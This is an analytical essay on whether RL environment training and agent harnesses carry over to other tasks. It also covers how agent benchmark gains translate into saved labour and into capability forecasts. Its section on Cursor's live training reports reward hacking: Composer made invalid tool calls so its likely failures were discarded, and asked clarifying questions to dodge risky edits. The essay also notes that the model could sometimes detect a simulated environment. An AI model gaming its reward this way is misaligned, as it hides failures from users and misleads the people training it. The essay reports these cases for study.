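In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two models in five environments, one at a time, and found that scores in the other environments rose slightly on average. The 3-billion-parameter model gained an average of 51 points in the environment it trained in and 3 points in the others, while the 7-billion-parameter model gained 41 and 3. But some scores fell sharply. Training the larger model in BabyAI, a simple grid world, cut its WebShop score from 29 to 10.

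Training carried over much better between tasks in the same environment. When Xi and colleagues trained the larger model only on the easier WebShop tasks, its score on the harder ones rose by 60 points.

In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (October 2025) tested whether training on simple tasks helps with complex ones. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on text adventure games with two rooms, three objects and four-step quests. Its success rate in games with eight rooms and twelve objects rose from 3% to 27%. Training with eight rooms but only three objects raised it to 51%, as high as training on the games with eight rooms and twelve objects.

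Longer quests were a bigger obstacle. On eight-step quests, the same two training methods reached only 12% and 21%, compared with 59% for direct training. This matters because the tasks that would save the most labour are usually long, while short ones are cheaper to build and grade. Larger models may handle the move from short to long tasks better. *CrossEnv* (2026) trained models on tasks of up to 14 tool calls and tested them on tasks of up to 28. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters kept improving on the longer tasks as training progressed, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model got worse late in training. If that pattern holds more widely, how well environment training carries over to longer tasks depends partly on the size of the base model.

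### Surge AI's tests on larger models

All of these experiments used small models, and most trained them in narrow, game-like settings. Surge AI trained a 122-billion-parameter model on tasks closer to office work (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, 2026). The 363 tasks, in 27 categories, involved spreadsheets, calendars, browsers and file systems, and a successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 turns. Surge AI then tested the model on benchmarks whose tasks and graders were kept out of training.

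| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks from the same collection | 10.0% | 27.5% | +17.5 |
| Toolathlon (work across many applications) | 22.2% | 31.8% | +9.6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (coding) | 20.5% | 26.3% | +5.8 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 54.8% | 60.1% | +5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 (calling tools correctly) | 55.7% | 59.2% | +3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command line) | 44.9% | 47.7% | +2.8 |

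The average gain on outside benchmarks was 5.4 points, about 30% of the gain on held-out tasks. In Xi and colleagues' experiment, that share was below 10%. The coding result is the most interesting because the training collection contained no software engineering. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of runs in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, so it may have learned a general habit of checking its work.

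Surge has a commercial interest in showing that its environments transfer, and the experiment has several weaknesses, which Mehta and colleagues mostly acknowledge. They modelled the training collection on Toolathlon and reused some of its tools, which may explain why the model's largest gain on an outside benchmark was there. They ran the full training only once. Before RL, the model also imitated 3,000 successful rollouts by Kimi K2.6, so some of the gain may have come from copying another model instead of from practice in the environments. Repeating RL on the same 363 tasks a second and third time eventually made the model worse, which suggests the tasks were running out of variety.

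An earlier Surge experiment had similar results. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues used RL to train GLM 4.6 in a simulated customer-support organisation. Its pass rate on held-out tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, and it gained 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside benchmarks. The largest of these gains was on retail customer service, which is close to what the model had practised.

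These experiments suggest that varied training on long tasks carries over partly to other work, and most to work that resembles the training tasks. Nobody has shown that training in a small set of environments can prepare agents for most occupations.

### Calendar Gym and the cost of a missing detail

Small simplifications in an environment can hide a large part of the job. Turing, which sells environments, built Calendar Gym, a simulated calendar system in which agents schedule meetings and manage permissions. In Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026), agents asked to give one user access to another's project calendar succeeded 89% of the time when the task included the calendar's exact identifier, and 41% when it described the calendar in ordinary language.

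In the second version, agents must also work out which calendar the user means. If the rest of the task was equally difficult in both versions, they got that step right only about 46% of the time (0.41 / 0.89). Some took the first match without checking it, and others invented identifiers.

This comparison of two versions of a task doesn't test training, but it shows how an environment can leave out a skill that users need. People at work say "Bob's project calendar" rather than the identifier "bob-projects". An environment that always supplies the identifier gives the agent no practice at finding it, and its held-out tasks wouldn't reveal the gap.

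### Training on live use

One way to avoid such gaps is to train on users' real requests. Cursor described its version, real-time RL, in March 2026. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. Simulating the computer also has limits. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes tell that it is in a fake environment.

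Cursor releases a version of Composer to users and converts their responses into rewards. It tracks, for example, whether an edit stays in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions, adjusts the model's weights and tests the new version for regressions before releasing it. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day, and the model learns mostly from its own recent behaviour.

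In a comparison with users of Composer 1.5, live training increased the persistence of edits by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13% and cut delays by 10.3%. These are modest improvements to a model that was already good enough for people to use. Live training would be a poor way to teach a model a new job from scratch, because customers would experience the early failures.

Live training also led to reward hacking. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Its edit rate was falling sharply before Cursor changed the reward.

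Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated grader, and that every hack reveals a flaw to fix. This is true of failures that users notice, but an edit with an undiscovered bug still earns a reward.

The method removes much of the transfer problem for Cursor, because the training tasks are the work itself. But user feedback is noisy, so each update needs a large amount of it, which only a product with many users can supply. Live training therefore helps most with work that people already give to agents, and much less in occupations where agents aren't yet useful.

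### Work that is slow or hard to grade

Most Composer users respond within an hour, and a five-hour cycle allows about 1,750 updates a year. If a sales plan is judged by the next quarter's revenue, feedback can come only four times a year. Revenue also depends on competitors, prices and luck, so each result is weak evidence of how good the plan was. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on coding to become rarer too as agents take on longer tasks, though each response should be clearer because the user will be judging finished work.

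A lab could reward something it can measure sooner, such as a manager's opinion of the plan, but the agent may then learn to write plans that managers like, whether or not the plans work. Expert rubrics, which Surge used in its customer-support simulation, work better when experts can list in advance what a good result must contain. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees noted that even in programming, many solutions pass the tests, and the tests don't measure which of them are better designed.

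Agents can also learn without a reward. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues had agents try alternatives to an expert's actions and observe what happened. The agents learned either to predict the results or to explain why the expert's choice was better. On unfamiliar household tasks, this raised success rates by 3 to 15 points compared with imitation alone. The method still requires expert examples and consequences that appear quickly, so it offers little help with the sales plan.

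Transfer may be the best hope for this kind of work. An agent that learns to check its sources and test its assumptions on tasks a program can grade may keep doing so on work that nobody can grade. But bad habits can transfer too. Lv and colleagues' model learned to answer even when the task was impossible, and a client would find such an answer much harder to spot in a strategy report than in a map lookup.

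### Automated environment building

Models increasingly build the environments that other models train in. Cursor's *Composer* page describes an older version of the model setting up and checking runnable coding environments for its successors. Skills learned in synthetic environments can also carry over to other tasks. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, training in such environments raised a model's scores by 7.8 points on MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark, and 9.8 points on a customer-service benchmark.

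The gains still shrink as tasks become less familiar. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) trained a model in environments generated from problems with known solutions. The model gained 0.56 on new tasks from the families it had practised and 0.63 on closely related families, but only 0.24 and 0.16 on two groups of more distant families.

Automating the building of environments could partly make up for weak transfer. If environments become cheap enough, a lab can build one for each kind of work instead of relying on skills to carry over from one kind to another. But the program that generates the tasks also has to check the answers. It can do this for refunds, calendars and many coding tasks. For a sales plan or a piece of legal advice, someone still has to decide what counts as a good result, no matter how many tasks the program generates.

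## Do higher scores become more useful work?

Users often have to judge an agent's work themselves, whether it is a sales plan or a software patch. The time this takes must be subtracted from the time the agent saves, so a rise in benchmark scores can bring a much larger or much smaller rise in productivity.

### What checking costs

Suppose an agent attempts tasks that each take a person an hour. It succeeds on 60% of them. The user needs 15 minutes to check each result, and she redoes the failures by hand. Her expected time per task is 15 + 0.4 × 60 = 39 minutes. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, checking takes $c$ minutes and the task takes $h$ minutes by hand, her expected time is

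$$T = c + (1-p)h.$$

The table shows what happens when the agent succeeds more often, when checking gets faster, and when both happen.

| Success rate | Checking time | Expected human time | Output per hour, compared with working by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 minutes | 39 minutes | 1.5 times |
| 80% | 15 minutes | 27 minutes | 2.2 times |
| 60% | 5 minutes | 29 minutes | 2.1 times |
| 80% | 5 minutes | 17 minutes | 3.5 times |

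Faster checking saves almost as much time here as a 20-point rise in the success rate. A harness that makes results easier to check can therefore save about as much time as a more capable model, though the model also affects checking time.

The two improvements also reinforce each other. Separately, they multiply output by 1.44 and 1.34. Together, they multiply it by 2.29, more than the 1.94 that multiplying the separate gains would give. As agents improve, checking takes up a larger share of the remaining time. With a 15-minute check, even an agent that never fails can only quadruple the user's output.

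Once failures are rare enough, she could save more time by not checking at all. Suppose she loses four hours to each undetected failure. When the agent succeeds 90% of the time, she spends an average of 21 minutes per task by checking everything and 24 by checking nothing, so she should check. At 98%, the averages are about 16 minutes and 5, so she can stop checking and cut her time per task from 21 minutes to 5. Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, suggests that programmers may need an agent to be right 95% to 99% of the time before they accept its work without much verification. He offers this as a possible explanation for disappointing results in real work, but nobody has measured the threshold.

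The formula also shows why experts may gain the least. If the user knows the code well enough to do the task herself in 20 minutes, using the original agent takes her 15 + 0.4 × 20 = 23 minutes, so she would be faster without it.

### Trials with experienced programmers

In a 2025 trial, METR recruited 16 developers who had contributed to large open-source projects for about five years and had them work on 246 real issues. For each issue, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

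The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to make them about 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. Becker reports that screen recordings pointed to several possible causes, including having to explain tasks to the AI when the developers already knew the solution, and having to check and fix unreliable output.

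These tools are now long out of date, and METR had trouble updating the result. For the follow-up, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective. Working time also became harder to measure, because developers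 often worked on something else while an agent ran.

Neither trial shows whether models, training or harnesses caused the apparent improvement, because METR randomised only whether people could use AI. Between the trials, the models changed, and developers gained practice and began using agents such as Claude Code and Codex more widely.

### Estimates from transcripts and code

People increasingly refuse to work without AI, so some researchers now estimate how long finished work would have taken without it. METR tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. It used a language model to estimate, from a summary of each transcript, how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. METR then divided that estimate by the time the staff member spent working with Claude Code.

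The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold, but METR treats them as soft upper bounds on the true productivity gains. In most of 34 test cases, the language model estimated longer times than people did. The transcripts also leave out work that staff chose to do without AI.

The method can also miss time people spend checking work. METR counted only ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message, so half an hour of reading a patch without typing might add nothing to the total.

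Meetings and other unassisted work reduce the overall gain further. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours with Claude Code, working four times as fast, and four hours in meetings. She does the equivalent of 16 + 4 = 20 hours of work in an eight-hour day, a 2.5-fold gain. But this assumes she has a use for 16 hours' worth of code. If her job needs only the four hours' worth she used to write by hand, she finishes it in one hour and still spends four in meetings. Eight hours of work then takes five, a 1.6-fold gain.

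People also take on different work when AI makes it faster. One staff member reviewed eight code changes and wouldn't have made about half of them without AI. METR later distinguished the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in value. Suppose a programmer used to fix one bug an hour. With AI, she can fix a bug in 50 minutes, or build a small internal tool in 30 minutes that would have taken five hours by hand. If a tool is worth 70% as much as a bug fix, she should build two tools an hour, which are worth 1.4 bug fixes. Her gain is 1.2-fold on old tasks, tenfold on new ones and 1.4-fold in value. METR's survey of 349 technical workers found a median self-reported gain in value of 1.4-fold to 2-fold, though the 2025 trial showed how wrong such reports can be.

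The transcripts hint that workflow affects time savings. All seven people used the same product in the same month, so changes over time can't explain the differences between them. The person with the largest time savings ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged 1.05 to 1.52. Running agents in parallel may have saved that person a lot of time, but METR can't rule out other causes. The seven people had different jobs, and the extra tasks may have been less valuable.

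Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code of Codex. It used three language models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an engineer without AI, then added up the estimates for 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates totaled more than 24 hours on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier.

The 2% is only two days out of 101. The next two quarters have more data and put the share at 1% or less, so nearly all of the rise came in 2026. The estimates are also rough. For a typical change, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats them as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built differently.

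These contributors were building a harness, and many presumably used it in that work. OpenAI also released new models over the same period. Kourabi and Patel claim that the GPT-5 series kept GPT-4o's base. If so, part of the rise came without a change of base model. But they wrote in January 2026, before most of the rise, and Epoch AI's data don't show which models the engineers used.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

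OpenAI measures how often its agents finish work that its researchers give them, and published its latest figures in *Research acceleration* (2026) in November. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from an estimated 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

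When an agent's success rate doubles, a researcher's output less than doubles. If a task takes three hours by hand and 30 minutes to check, and researchers redo every failure from scratch, the expected human time falls from about 169 minutes at 23% success to 127 minutes at 46%. They therefore complete about a third more tasks per hour. This may understate the gain, because an attempt that needs help can still be useful. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports an earlier OpenAI finding that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

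The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs finished models. Giving an agent a task saves time only if checking takes less than $p \times h$, the success rate times the time the task would take a person. For a three-hour task, that limit is 142 minutes at the success rate for monitoring and 45 minutes at the rate for inference code. A researcher who learns to delegate more monitoring and less inference code raises the overall success rate without any change to the agent.

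OpenAI's task mix changed between March and October, so better delegation may explain part of the increase. OpenAI also released new models during those months, and the published figures don't divide the increase among these causes.

It is even harder to tell how much more research gets done. Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but eWeek points out that researchers also had much more computing power. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop".

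METR has tried to measure the effect of AI assistance on a whole company's output. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times its historical rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks AI assistance probably explains most of the acceleration, but it had no controlled comparison, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Progress on benchmarks is also a doubtful measure of useful work.

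### Changing one part and keeping the rest

A trial can isolate the model's effect by giving people the same task and randomly assigning them different models. METR piloted this design in November 2026. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains a model further) run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

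This is much better evidence about models than the earlier trials, because random assignment keeps differences in skill or choice of task from systematically favouring one group. It also measures human time instead of an agent's solo score. But it was a pilot with a single task, whose results are unusually easy to check because anyone can time a script. On work that takes longer to check, the same model improvement would probably save a smaller share of the time.

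The pilot also can't separate the effect of scale from that of training. Fable 5 belongs to the line of models that began with Claude Mythos Preview, so it probably has a larger base model than Opus 4.6, and its post-training is newer. Either difference could account for most of the 1.8-fold speed-up.

Cursor's live training of Composer 1.5 comes closer to isolating the effect of post-training, because neither the base model nor the workflow had to change. The gains were small, but they came from only one training method, applied to a model that people already found useful. Cursor also didn't measure how many hours users saved.

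Vats and Golev compared harnesses while keeping the model fixed. They found only small differences in pass rates, but agents failed in different ways depending on the harness. In Goose, they mostly failed through faulty reasoning. In OpenHands-SDK, they tended to fail at verification or run out of turns, and in OpenCode they often sat in idle loops until time ran out. Both models they tested showed these patterns, so the harnesses probably cause them.

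Such differences affect how much attention an agent needs, even when its score stays the same. Vats and Golev describe turns in which the agent does nothing as a "wait tax" on the developer. A developer watching the agent loses that time, while one running several agents may hardly notice. Their experiment didn't include human users, so it can't show how much time developers lose.

### The price of a solved task

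The harnesses differed most in token use. With the same model, one harness could use up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

A gap that large can wipe out most of the value of the time saved. In the original example, the agent saves its user 21 minutes per task, worth $21 if her time costs $60 an hour. If each attempt costs $0.50 in an efficient harness, she gains $20.50. At 40 times the cost, an attempt costs $20 and she gains only $1. In practice, the price gap may be smaller than the token gap, because model providers often charge less for text that a harness sends repeatedly.

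The cost matters less when labour is expensive. For a lawyer whose time costs $400 an hour, 21 minutes are worth $140, and even the wasteful harness leaves her $120 ahead. This may be partly why OpenAI tolerates such heavy use. The median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that some reached $23,000. A researcher who costs $2,400 a day would have to double her output to justify the median use at list prices, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower.

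A larger base model's extra ability also has to be worth its higher running cost on each task. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) remark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2 already costs too much to be worth using for many tasks. For those tasks, training a cheaper model further, as with Composer 2.5, may raise productivity more than using a better but more expensive base model.

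### Missing knowledge or poor execution

How to fix an agent's failures depends on their cause. If an agent doesn't know how to value a company, a better harness won't help much unless it supplies that knowledge. If the agent knows the method but reads the wrong spreadsheet cell, a check or more practice might be enough.

Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on which is more common. Investment bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote 480 tasks set in 33 simulated projects, which averaged 166 files each. In a sample of 96 tasks, experts who hadn't written them took an average of 1.37 hours per task. Eight models attempted every task eight times, and an attempt passed only if it met every criterion. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the time.

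The repeated attempts show which tasks a model could solve at least occasionally. The table groups the tasks on this basis for four of the models. The last column gives the share of a model's failed attempts that were on tasks it solved at least once.

| Model | Solved every time | Solved sometimes | Never solved | Failed attempts on tasks it had solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.0% | 29.0% | 60.0% | 22% |
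| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.4% | 23.3% | 63.3% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.5% | 30.8% | 62.7% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.8% | 25.2% | 66.0% | 19% |

Vidgen and colleagues conclude that agents can do complex professional work, but inconsistently. That is true of a quarter to a third of the tasks, which agents solve only sometimes. RL or a better harness might help them solve these regularly. GPT-5.2 passed 23% of the time, and would have passed 40% of the time if it had always solved the tasks it solved at least once. But around four-fifths of its failures were on tasks it never solved in eight attempts, so inconsistency can't be the main explanation.

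The agents could still have failed those tasks because of poor execution. One task is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio, using the share price from a valuation model and the earnings from a particular set of accounts. An agent that understood the ratio would fail every time if it kept opening the wrong accounts. About a third of all attempts by these four models met some but not all of the criteria, which also suggests the agents often understood part of the job.

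Vidgen and colleagues didn't separate failures caused by missing knowledge from those caused by poor execution. But they report that when a model both passed and failed the same task, the successful attempts took about six fewer steps, perhaps because the agent didn't get stuck repeating itself. Every model ran in the same basic ReAct harness, so we can't tell how many failures a different harness would have prevented.

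At a 24% success rate, an agent saves time on an 82-minute task only if the user can check the result in less than 20 minutes. Checking a single ratio that quickly would be easy if the user already knew where to find the figures, but checking a legal memo would be much harder.

Newer models do better, but high scores still don't ensure usable work. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the grading rubric (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which describes a later test, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, even though two of the models led its index of benchmark scores.

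The labour an agent saves depends on how easily people can find its errors, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that it saves 65% of the labour. An editor who can see at once which third of a draft is wrong may save most of the writing time, but she may save very little if she has to verify every claim.

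## How the answer changes forecasts of agent productivity

Few measurements of saved labour go back far enough to extrapolate, so forecasters mostly project what agents will be able to do and then estimate how much labour that will save. The projection depends on what has driven progress so far, because the trend will continue only if those causes do.

### How forecasters project ability

The best-known forecasting method extends METR's time-horizon trend. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR fits a curve for each agent, relating its chance of success to the time a task takes a human expert. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Forecasters plot these horizons on a logarithmic scale against release dates and extend the line.

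Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made such a forecast in January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. She set her median at 24 hours because recent progress looked faster, and her 80th percentile at about 40. By March, she considered her forecast much too conservative, because METR had already estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In November, METR found that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). That is roughly her 80th percentile, though METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

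Other forecasters extrapolate an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers more kinds of task but doesn't measure them in hours of work. Forecasters using either method assume, even if they don't say so, that harnesses and environment training will keep improving about as fast as they did during the fitted period. METR tries each new model on a small set of development tasks to choose a suitable harness before the main test, so better harnesses and better training have both helped raise its trend.

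A third method predicts ability from training compute. Its assumptions about the other parts depend on which models the forecaster compares. If they are small and large models that one lab trained the same way, the slope measures only the effect of scale, and the forecast leaves out any later progress in training methods and harnesses. A forecaster who fits the line to frontier models from different years attributes all the gains to compute, even though everything else improved too. That line would have misled anyone forecasting GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

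### Counting the same gain twice

Let $g$ be the number of times the horizon doubles in a year. If base models, post-training and harnesses each multiply the horizon independently, then

$$g = g_B + g_T + g_H.$$

A trend fitted to past agents measures the combined effect of every source of improvement. Faisal reports METR's latest estimate that agents' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is 3.3 doublings a year, or about tenfold growth. If post-training supplies 40% of those doublings, it multiplies the horizon by 2.5 each year, and everything else multiplies it by 4. A forecaster who extends the tenfold trend and then multiplies by 2.5 "for better environments" counts post-training twice and predicts 25-fold growth.

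An adjustment makes sense only if a part will contribute more or less than it did before. The forecaster could justify 25-fold growth by arguing that post-training will supply twice as many doublings a year as in the past.

The same reasoning applies to a slowdown in pretraining. Suppose base models also supply 40% of the doublings and harnesses the other 20%. If base models stop improving, growth falls from 3.3 doublings a year to 2, and the horizon grows fourfold a year instead of tenfold. Training and harnesses drive most of the gains in this example, but the forecast would still fall by more than half. It would fall further if new training methods work less well on an older base model.

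### One-off gains and faster growth

A better harness can move a forecast forward without changing how fast agents improve afterwards. If the horizon starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $D$ months, a harness that multiplies it by $k$ gives

$$k\,H_0\,2^{t/D} = H_0\,2^{(t + D\log_2 k)/D}.$$

If a better harness multiplies an agent's time horizon by $k$, and horizons double every $D$ months, the agent reaches every later milestone $D\log_2 k$ months sooner. For $k=1.5$, that is 0.58 of a doubling time, or 2.1 months at METR's latest rate. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would need two doublings, or 7.2 months, to reach a working month of 160 hours. With the better harness, it would get there in 5.1 months, and its lead would still be 2.1 months two years later.

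A one-off gain therefore saves less time when models improve quickly. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole period since 2019. At that rate, the same harness would have saved nearly four months.

Harness gains will change the growth rate only if they keep coming faster than they did in the past. If engineers found a factor of 1.5 every year beyond the improvements already in the trend, the doubling time would fall from 3.6 months to 3.1. After three years, the forecast would be about six months ahead of the old trend.

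The forecaster also has to measure $k$ relative to the harnesses used to measure the trend. METR found no significant advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own harnesses, so switching to either may barely change a forecast based on METR's data. A company replacing a badly matched harness could gain much more, but that gain would only bring it up to the trend.

A value of $k$ from short tasks may not hold for long ones either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly with the logarithm of human time. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

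### The acceleration since 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress has sped up on four measures: its capabilities index, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics index, and WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. It fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones. On the first three measures, the best overall fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep.

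The higher starting point is a one-off gain, but the steeper slope would matter more over time. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. Labs also began using more RL, longer reasoning and more computing power per answer at about the same time, so the data can't separate their effects.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent RL hasn't focused on. But the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect.

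The acceleration may mean that RL has permanently increased the rate of progress. Labs used to scale mainly pretraining, and now they can also scale environments.

On the other reading, RL compute grew unusually fast because it started small. Suppose a lab's total training compute triples every year, while RL's share rises from 1% to 50% over two years. RL compute then grows 450-fold over those two years, or 4.4 doublings a year. Once the share stops rising, RL compute can grow only as fast as the total, at 1.6 doublings a year. If progress depends on the growth of RL compute, it should slow sharply at that point. Some people who hold this view think the rapid increase in RL compute will leave progress less than a year ahead of the older trend.

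The two readings give forecasts that differ nearly eightfold after two years. Starting from a horizon of 40 hours, the latest rate would give about 4,100 hours, or two working years, and the 196-day doubling time would give about 530 hours, or three working months. That difference is far larger than the effect of almost any harness.

Forecasters who favoured the catch-up reading expected the slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate shows no sign of it yet, which counts somewhat against their forecast, but the period they predicted has not ended.

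AI assistance in AI research could also be hiding a slowdown in the returns to RL. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR thought this assistance probably explained most of the company's recent acceleration. If so, the time-horizon trend could stay steep even after RL's share of compute levels off. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. That forecast depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next, and hardly at all on whether the improvement came from pretraining, RL or a harness.

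### Whether better environments will produce a jump

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (Redwood Research, September 2025), Ryan Greenblatt expected better RL environments to drive a substantial part of progress over the following year or two, but thought they were "already priced into the existing trend". He was disputing the argument, made by some people at the time, that labs had scaled up RL using poor environments and that progress would leap ahead once they had good ones.

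His reason is that a smooth trend is the sum of many advances, each of which can look like a breakthrough to the people working on it. If labs ran out of such advances, the trend would slow. A forecaster should therefore expect to see promising new methods even when progress is only continuing at its usual pace.

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought that a large increase in RL might bring time horizons of eight hours by August, but he later changed his mind. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) found that progress had sped up without a very large jump, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024.

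One reply is that labs had only just begun to take environment quality seriously, so past progress couldn't include the benefit. Greenblatt answers that the extra effort would come from other projects that were nearly as valuable. Labs have always moved people and money toward whatever looked most promising, and the trend already includes the effect of those shifts. Good environments would push progress above the trend only if they were far better than the alternatives, and he saw little public evidence of that.

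Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Greenblatt's essay, looked at how long companies took to copy earlier advances. Anthropic took about a year and a half to match OpenAI's chatbots, and Google took longer. If RL follows the same schedule, labs would not start doing it well until 2026 or 2027, and results from 2025 would provide little evidence about its potential.

Others expected a jump once models could build good environments for one another. Greenblatt thought the models' help would arrive gradually, because they would assist human builders long before they could replace them. Some also suggested that labs were wasting much of their compute on botched training runs and would soon fix the problem. He replied that even a fourfold gain in effective compute equals only about half a year of progress.

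The horizon has since grown faster than the trend he extrapolated. It rose from 2.3 hours with GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 40 hours with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, doubling roughly every three months. He had expected agents to complete half of month-long, easily checked tasks in about three years. At METR's latest rate, they would do so in the first half of 2027, more than a year earlier than he expected.

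This counts against his expectation of steady progress, though the change in METR's tasks makes the comparison rough. It doesn't show that training in environments caused the difference, because labs also trained larger base models and used AI more in their research. His warning about double-counting still holds, because the new, faster trend already includes the effects of even more environment training.

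The argument is much weaker for occupations where labs have done little environment training. METR's trend comes mainly from tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. If nobody has yet built good environments for insurance claims, past progress on claims can't include their effect, and the first good environments could cause a jump in agents' performance on claims while the overall trend stays smooth.

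### Two earlier attempts to forecast these gains

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts improvements made after pretraining into equivalent amounts of training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ reaches a certain score with a new tool, and would have needed compute $C'$ to reach the same score without it. The tool's *compute-equivalent gain* is $C'/C$.

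For example, researchers trained Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so on those benchmarks, learning to use tools helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The table shows some other estimates.

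| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on some benchmarks | About 0.1% | 1 times |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent harness | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
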